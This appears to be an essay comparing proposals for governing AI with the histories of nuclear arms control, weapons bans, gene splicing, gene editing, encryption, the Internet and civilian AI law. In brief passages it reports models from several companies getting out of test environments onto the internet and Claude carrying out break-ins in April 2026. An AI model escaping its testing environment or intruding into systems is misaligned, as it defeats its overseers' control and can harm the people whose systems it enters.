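The first serious proposal for controlling nuclear weapons predates the bomb. Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb within a few years of the Americans, whatever they kept secret. He expected Soviet leaders to see the weapon as a threat and race to match it if they first heard of it when somebody used it. He therefore proposed that Britain and America tell them beforehand that it existed, without the technical details, so that an offer of joint control might look sincere.

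Winston Churchill received Bohr in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Franklin Roosevelt was friendlier that August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information to the Russians. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the secrecy gained Churchill and Roosevelt little time, and it gave Stalin a reason to distrust them. Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, and nobody has found good evidence that a frank conversation in 1944 would have persuaded him to accept joint control.

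The American government came to support international control after Hiroshima. A report of March 1946, written largely by Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The report argued that inspectors would struggle to tell peaceful plants from military ones if countries ran both, but if only the authority could lawfully run such plants, finding a national one would be enough to prove a violation.

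Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan at the United Nations, added conditions. The authority would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all existing bombs, and discuss controls afterwards.

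Each order favoured the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Stalin was also unlikely to give up the veto in a United Nations where America's friends had a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

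### The agency of 1957 and the treaty of 1968

The next proposal, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" of December 1953, was much less demanding. It offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to use it for weapons. It led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors at first checked only the material and equipment that states placed under its supervision. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, argues that the programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also created many of the controls that later limited them.

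A ban on nuclear tests nearly failed over inspections too. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors mattered because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake from a distance. The governments never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Fallout from tests like Castle Bravo had alarmed the public for years, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis had shown both leaders how easily a war might start.

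The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rested on a different fear that the rivals shared. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes "a tacit partnership" between Washington and Moscow, which both expected a wave of new nuclear states and began serious talks in 1965. States that had already tested a weapon agreed not to help others get one and to negotiate on disarmament. The rest agreed not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check their civilian plants. The treaty defined a nuclear state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, which made the line between the two groups unfair but very clear.

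President Kennedy warned in 1963 that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". By 1975, at most seven had nuclear weapons. Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever acquired them, and nine have them today because South Africa dismantled its own. North Korea became the tenth only in this century. However, Kennedy was describing a possibility that he wanted to prevent.

The treaty's share in explaining the difference is disputed. An article in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, attributes most of the difference to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan stopped early weapons work because of heavy American pressure and promises of protection. Sweden and Switzerland found the programmes too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria.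 India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb because they were determined to have it. The article also notes that France and China, two of the five nuclear states the treaty recognises, joined only in 1992.

That is a useful corrective, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped. American pressure on South Korea worked partly because the country had a treaty to ratify and inspectors could then check whether it complied. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. A government that wanted a bomb therefore had to stay out of the treaty, leave it or cheat, and any of these choices gave other governments warning.

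### Autonomous weapons

One similarity between military AI and the Hague pattern is that talks began before the first reported use. In 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They held the first talks in May 2014.

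A UN panel later reported what may have been their first use. According to Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, forces loyal to the Libyan government used a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in March 2020. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. But the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone, and it is unclear whether the drones were flying in an autonomous mode at the time. The date of first harm from this technology is therefore uncertain, and it could be decades earlier if one counts older weapons that home in on radar signals by themselves.

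The talks produced very little. Nezavisne's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica* reported that in December 2021 diplomats who had hoped to start work on a treaty agreed only to keep talking, and that Russia, India and the United States doubted a treaty was needed. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* (2022) found that eight years of discussion had produced almost no common ground, and that ten more days of meetings were planned for the following year.

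In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed over the last night. A clear majority had backed a binding agreement by 2028. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two in the morning it had become a promise to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

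Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, spreads the responsibility more widely. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and says diplomats found the Americans more willing to compromise than the Russians. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could have blocked the decision.

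Government experts now have two years to draft rules and to recommend whether they should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the path to a binding agreement "is still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Even if the experts succeed on time, states would still have to ratify the result, so a binding rule is unlikely before 2029. A rule that year would come nine years after first use in Libya, a shorter gap than for the Geneva Protocol or the test ban. AI is not yet late by the standards of weapons law, but armed drones are likely to change more in those nine years than most weapons have over a similar period.

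### Why the early bans failed

States easily agreed to the 1899 bans on gas shells and on bombing from balloons, and to the 1925 ban on germ warfare, because nobody had yet built a military plan around these weapons. For the same reason, nobody thought hard about how to enforce the bans. The drafters had to describe weapons they had never seen. For example, they wrote "projectiles" because they expected gas to come in shells. They also had no idea which countries would want the weapons most, so they couldn't make sure that those countries were bound. None of the bans covered research or manufacture, so a government could develop and produce the weapons without breaking its promise.

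Early bans sometimes work. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. China and the United States had both developed such weapons, but no army was known to have used one in battle. The ban has held reasonably well. Armies lost little by accepting it, because they could kill or wound the same soldiers by other means and could still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

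Low military value seems to have made gas easier to ban too. Gas caused roughly one in a hundred of the military deaths in the First World War, and once troops had masks, it slowed both armies but decided little. A weapon's military value can also rise again while the weapon remains just as cruel. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the 1997 treaty against landmines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion.

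Verification is a second reason some treaties held. The test ban covered only explosions that other countries could detect, and chemical inspectors could watch stockpiles being burned. The biological convention had no inspectors and its violations were harder to detect. The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale. Inspections can still fail, as they did in Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency sought stronger powers to inspect undeclared sites only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

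Shared fear matters most when a weapon is too useful to give up. The nuclear powers kept their bombs, but they were equally afraid that two dozen other governments would get them. The evidence for each of these explanations is limited, because there are only a handful of treaties and the three conditions often occur together.

Autonomous weapons do poorly on two of the three conditions, military value and verification. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of AI weapons and want fewer limits on building them, so the military value is high. Verification would be harder than for any earlier weapon, because the same drone can wait for a human order or act without one, depending on its software. The third condition, shared fear, is more hopeful. Antena 3 reports that Donald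 Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control over such weapons in the same week as the Geneva conference.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate it in another forum, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The ICRC notes that 163 states supported a call at the UN in October to negotiate a treaty. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

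### The dispute over nuclear governance as a model for AI

Rules on autonomous weapons would cover only one use of AI. Many people want international control of advanced AI as a whole, usually with the nuclear system as a model. Röhrlich recounts in *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* that Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited it as an example. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the same company, has proposed something closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with good enough regulation at home could own powerful AI chips.

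In AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) give three reasons why controlling AI the way countries control nuclear weapons won't work. First, AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and whose most important political use is the bomb. Second, AI lacks an ingredient that a few countries can withhold from everyone else. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel for uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them on machines from one Dutch supplier, but smugglers have reportedly moved many to China and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other states treat that country, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually.

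The last point may be the most serious for anyone drafting a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could divide states by a public event, a nuclear explosion before a certain date. A treaty on AI would need a threshold such as the computing power used in training, and developers could stay just below it or make it obsolete with more efficient methods. The argument about ingredients is less decisive. A cartel can be useful even if it is temporary, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls buy time. They think governments should focus on sector-by-sector rules instead, and they cite the US Food and Drug Administration and the body that sets standards for international aviation as examples to follow. Those bodies deal well with products that many countries make, but it is less clear what they would do about a company training a dangerous model for its own use.

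The *Foreign Affairs* article is more favorable to international control but argues that the nuclear record looks better than it was. It attributes much of the 81 years without nuclear war to luck, citing the Soviet submarine that came close to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis. It also argues that AI has had no event like Hiroshima and Nagasaki to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models that got out of test environments and onto the internet, but these incidents did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. The article says it would be too dangerous to wait for something worse.

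The dates of the nuclear treaties complicate this argument. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when fear of the bomb was freshest. Binding limits took another 17 years, and they followed the Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. No widely known biological attack preceded the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, since few people outside Asia knew then about Japan's 1940 plague attack on Ningbo. A disaster is therefore neither necessary nor enough to produce a treaty. It probably helps a treaty last, because voters and officials who remember the harm will accept inspections. A catastrophe caused by AI could also push governments to build their own systems faster, as Hiroshima pushed Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb programme.

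Those who want an agency reply that the danger is plain to the people who know it best. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, notes that governments don't let private companies own nuclear weapons and put even civilian reactors under an elaborate international system. Yet they ask nothing similar, he argues, of companies whose own leaders compare their products to weapons material. Röhrlich's history counters the objection that rivals won't cooperate, because the IAEA began during a tense phase of the Cold War. The agency also began weak, and was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors a general task. An agency for AI therefore wouldn't need the world to agree on a complete set of rules before it opened.

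There is also disagreement about whether to start with a treaty or with domestic law. Ro Khanna, a congressman and Democratic presidential hopeful, wants an international treaty with inspections modelled on the Cold War arms agreements, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for starting at home, since it came 11 years before the IAEA. But the act also ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

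Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI that poses a serious risk of widespread harm, needs large resources and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. This conditional answer fits the record better than a general verdict on the nuclear analogy. Training the most advanced models meets the last two conditions because it currently needs enormous data centres, but running a copied model on a few machines doesn't. An agency could therefore plausibly watch the few places where new frontier models are trained, provided it did so before cheaper methods made those places unnecessary. The United States and China would still have to settle whether the leader should stop before or after inspections begin, the same question that divided Baruch and Gromyko.

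## When rules came for genetic engineering, encryption, the Internet and civilian AI

Most rules that AI companies face today are national and state laws, and biology and computing offer closer precedents for those than arms treaties do. Vermeer compared four technologies whose rules influential people had proposed copying for AI, and rated each on characteristics that affect how well rules work.

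| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for dual use in genetic engineering refers to the biology of the 1970s. In the wide sense of "dual use" it would be a "yes", because biologists feared they might turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones.

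Vermeer did not rate AI because he thinks the answers depend on how it develops. A nuclear-style system is only one of the options he considers. If AI turns out to pose little risk, engineers could largely govern it themselves, as they do the Internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers following the geneticists' example and warns against copying the controls on encryption.

He also writes that nobody building the Internet thought it threatened lives, whereas people have associated AI with such dangers "from its inception". That is true of Turing and Wiener, but not of the 1955 proposal by AI's founders.

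### Gene splicing: a pause that held

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the course's instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg couldn't be certain the experiment was safe, so he postponed it. Pollack's warning came about two years before anyone cloned spliced genes in bacteria.

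In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer transferred genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. Leo Szilárd had sought similar restraint from physicists in 1939 but failed because of one team in Paris.

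About 140 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes an evening session at which lawyers explained negligence, liability and the powers of government agencies. The talk alarmed the scientists and made them determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted to resume most experiments with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, and Cohen.

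Sources give different dates for the rules that followed, mostly because they count different events. Vermeer puts the American guidelines in 1975. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) gives June 1976, and the National Library of Medicine gives July 1976. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH released its full guidelines in June 1976, and the government's official journal printed them in July. The first rules therefore took effect two years after Cohen and Boyer's experiment, before anyone was known to have been hurt.

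The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers (P4). Biological containment used weakened bacteria, and at the middle level only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

Compliance was high largely because the NIH paid for most of the research and could stop paying. Scientists also felt a professional duty and were used to guidance from NIH committees. Self-interest played a part too. *Trust in Science*, a comparison of Asilomar with later debates on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". It also helped that the pause was short and covered only some experiments. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) adds that a European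 organisation of molecular biologists helped to shape the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

The rules worked less well once money was at stake. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's colleagues discovered the breach in February but kept working with the results for several weeks before someone destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The rules required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human gene. Boyer's new company, Genentech, lawfully avoided this requirement by paying chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

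The guidelines did not cover privately funded research. Congress considered several bills to cover it but passed none, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977. By then experience was beginning to suggest that the danger was small, and the NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines from the end of 1978.

### Gene editing: a rule that one man broke

By 2013 biologists had a much more precise tool, CRISPR-Cas9, which can change a human embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants will inherit. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the statement from an international summit that December, supported laboratory research, including work on embryos. But the organisers also said it would be irresponsible at that time to use heritable editing in patients, according to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International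 Summit* (2018).

The second summit met in November 2018, just after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese ministry rules already forbade this. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew of the project and didn't stop it. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

The rule therefore came early enough, but enforcement failed. In the 1970s anyone who wanted to splice genes usually needed a grant from a funder that monitored the work. He Jiankui needed embryos, a few willing couples and a fairly small team. The subject had also become harder to agree on. Asilomar had dealt with laboratory accidents, and its opening speaker had told participants to leave out the genetic engineering of people and any military use. By 2015 the debate was entirely about engineering people, and Vermeer thinks ethical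 disputes are harder to settle than technical ones.

Scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, but this time many of their leading colleagues thought one would be unhelpful. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations asked for a ten-year halt (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call, arguing that few patients need the technique and that it may cause unintended changes.

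Investors are less patient. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies. One of them closed in March 2026, and its co-founder started another, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics wants to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company is still testing its method on cells eight years after He Jiankui's announcement, so the laws and appeals may have slowed embryo editing even though they didn't prevent its first use.

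### Encryption: controls that came first and failed

Until the 1970s, strong encryption was almost entirely confined to governments, and two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient has the key to decrypt it. This let strangers communicate securely, which later made online shopping and banking practical.

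The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. By Vermeer's account, it tried and failed to stop another government agency from funding academic research on cryptography. It then turned to the rules on arms exports, and a learned society was warned that its planned symposium would break those rules. The press portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking publicly with academics instead, who agreed to let it review some research within limits.

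Conflict over encryption soon resumed because the technology came to matter to far more people than academics. The government still classed it as a munition, and companies could not export strong products unless they kept a spare key for authorised requests. For much of the 1990s, the usual export limit was a 40-bit key. Such a key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

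By then the policy was losing support. A 1996 report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Software companies complained of lost sales, and courts began to treat code as speech. The government lifted most of the controls within a few years.

Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the people the agencies worried about most could still get it. The controls also made ordinary users less safe. Programmers had built weak "export-grade" options into common software, and in 2015, long after the controls ended, researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

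Encryption was regulated very early, since arms export rules covered it before public-key cryptography existed. The rules failed partly because encryption changed from a military tool into something ordinary businesses needed.

More recently, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The two companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks.

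This request is easier to defend than the one in the 1970s. The agency then wanted to stop the public from getting stronger encryption, whereas now it is apparently worried about new ways to break encryption. Ordinary users also benefit if nobody publishes an attack before engineers have repaired the systems it would break. But if the research stops, the repairs may take longer. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause by two companies could therefore give engineers some time for repairs, but probably not much.

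### The Internet: open by design

The Internet's engineers wanted to connect existing networks without putting anyone in charge of the whole. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basic method in 1974. Engineers developed it through documents called Requests for Comments, which anyone could read and criticise. The American government paid for much of the early work, and in 1995 it handed the main network over to private companies.

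Vermeer considers the Internet perhaps the best example of government and industry sharing control of a technology. This arrangement left governments with less power than they sometimes wanted. The Internet engineers' main standards body once refused an American request to change its protocols so that the authorities could lawfully intercept communications. Vermeer illustrates the Collingridge dilemma with the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, suggesting that a different early design might have made censorship harder.

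The Internet's early engineers worried about privacy and information security, but they didn't foresee that hospitals and power stations would depend on the network. The main American law against breaking into computers dates from 1986, two years before Robert Tappan Morris released his self-copying program. Prosecutors used that law to convict him, but it required nothing of the people who designed the network.

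### Civilian AI: rules on products

Most AI law also applies to use or sale. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that only develop the technology or use it themselves. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, generally does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market.

The EU has also postponed some of the Act's most demanding requirements. Systems the Act calls high-risk, such as software for choosing between job applicants, were due to comply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*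 (2026) dates the start of that ban to December 2026, nine years after the first deepfakes.

Driverless cars are an exception to this pattern, because some American states regulated testing early. Nevada did so in 2012, and California required permits from 2014. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for a California permit, and the state revoked the registrations of its test cars. The company moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed it and companies could test with very little oversight. Fifteen months later one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg there. California's permit rule covered cars still in development and was in force before her death, but Uber could avoid it by testing in another state.

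### Civilian AI: rules on development

Two laws now cover more of the development of frontier models. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10^25 calculations, which can happen well before release. But a company could train a model, use it only for its own research and largely avoid these duties.

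California's frontier law, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but companies do not need its approval under the law to train or use a model.

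International commitments are weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies promised on 9 November to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. That timetable is ambitious, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years from the start of serious talks.

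Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would regulate development more directly than any of these. They would give the American government power to block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable whenever a leading company writes the rules for its field. But a ban on certain training runs would also restrict Anthropic, and the biologists at Asilomar had a stake in their own rules too.

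Anthropic has meanwhile imposed some limits on itself. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

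In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals have made no matching promise. The delay does very little to slow the field, but it may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security.

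### Was AI regulated early or late?

The table below compares the dates of some of the first binding rules in each field with the demonstration and harm dates. AI has two demonstration dates, 2012 for the image-recognition contest and 2022 for the launch of ChatGPT.

| Rule | From first working version | From first serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 year after the first bomb test | 1 year after Hiroshima |
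| NIH interim rules on gene splicing, 1975 | 2 years after Cohen and Boyer's experiment | No known harm |
| Chinese rules against implanting edited embryos, 2003 | 12 years before the first edited human embryos | 15 years before He's announcement |
| US export controls on encryption | Before public-key cryptography | No agreed date |
| US computer-crime law, 1986 | 3 years after the Internet adopted its present basic protocol | 2 years before Morris's program |
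| Nevada's rules on testing driverless cars, 2012 | 7 years after cars first finished a long desert race | 6 years before Herzberg's death |
| China's rules on public generative AI, 2023 | 11 years after the contest, 1 after ChatGPT | 6 years after the first deepfakes |
| California's frontier law, 2026 | 14 years after the contest, 4 after ChatGPT | Months before the first known break-ins by AI agents |

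Rules on the development of general AI models took longer to arrive after the technology was first demonstrated than rules on nuclear material or gene splicing did. This holds whether AI is dated from 2012 or 2022, although the gap is much smaller with the later date. Counting from the Logic Theorist in 1956 would greatly exaggerate the delay, because a program that proved theorems did not need regulation.

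Whether the law came before or after harm depends on which harm one chooses. It came after the harm from deepfakes and before the harm from driverless cars. California's law took effect about three months before April 2026, when Claude made the earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic later found in its records. That law mainly requires companies to tell the state about their risks, and it did not prevent the break-ins.

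Most of the rules in this table came before any known serious harm, contrary to Musk's account of how rules normally arise. The list is short and includes only technologies that people thought worth regulating, so it can't show what usually happens, only that early rules are possible and that several of them failed.

### Why rules held in laboratories and not for code

In the 1970s, genetic engineering researchers depended on a single funder, the government, and worked in places that colleagues and inspectors could visit. The government could wait until a laboratory broke the rules and then withdraw its funding. Officials could not control encryption software this way, because once one copy had left the country, anyone could make more, and foreign companies could sell products that American companies could not.

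The government used both kinds of control on bird flu experiments like those published in 2012, and found it much easier to withhold money than information. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that restrictions on publishing the 2012 results lasted only a few months, until the researchers had revised a paper. A freeze on federal funding for such work lasted from 2014 to 2017.

It also matters whom a rule burdens. The gene-splicing biologists gave up a few experiments for a while, and the safeguards protected their own staff. Encryption controls became more expensive every year as trade moved online, and they left users more exposed. He Jiankui's case is a reason not to trust laboratories as such, because he worked in one too. Unlike He Jiankui, the biologists had a funder that could stop them and colleagues who would object in time.

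Frontier AI shares features with both genetic engineering and encryption. Its data centres are as easy to find as a P4 laboratory, but its finished weights are as easy to copy as an encryption program, so rules on training are more likely to work than rules meant to recall a model that has already spread. AI companies also raise their own money, as Genentech did, so a government cannot control them just by withholding grants. It would need licences, fines or control over chips.

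Agreement is also harder to reach on AI. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 pause partly to a small community that agreed the risks were real. But he points out that even many signatories of the 2023 open letter on AI ignored the pause it called for. The 2026 requests from employees and executives for a slower pace suggest that opinion inside the companies has shifted since he wrote. It is still unclear whether they would accept the burdens of a binding rule.

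### How to tell whether early rules work

A lack of accidents wouldn't prove that rules on AI development work. Gene splicing has had almost no accidents, but the danger was probably small to begin with, so the guidelines may have prevented very little. Fredrickson argued that a fair judgement of Asilomar should ignore that the feared hazards never appeared, since nobody at the conference could have known they wouldn't.

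Comparing developers under different rules would give better evidence. California's law makes this possible because frontier developers with revenue just above $500 million have duties that those just below do not. If both groups let independent investigators search their records in the same way, and the larger companies had fewer serious incidents among models of similar ability, the law would probably be part of the reason. Comparing only reported incidents would be misleading, because the larger companies have to report more of them. There may also be too few companies near the threshold for a firm answer.

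Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide a more direct test. The company could record every serious fault its staff find during the wait, and how many of those faults would otherwise have affected its research. If staff repeatedly found dangerous behaviour, most of it only in the last few days, that would be a good argument for the longer period Amodei proposes. If they found nothing new in several models, the company would need either better tests or a different precaution.

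Any such study should also count what developers do elsewhere. A state that requires permits may record fewer accidents because companies have become more careful, or because they have moved their riskiest work across the border. For example, a study of California's driverless-car rules in 2018 would have made them look very successful if it left out Arizona, where Uber had moved test cars from California and where one of its cars killed a pedestrian that year.
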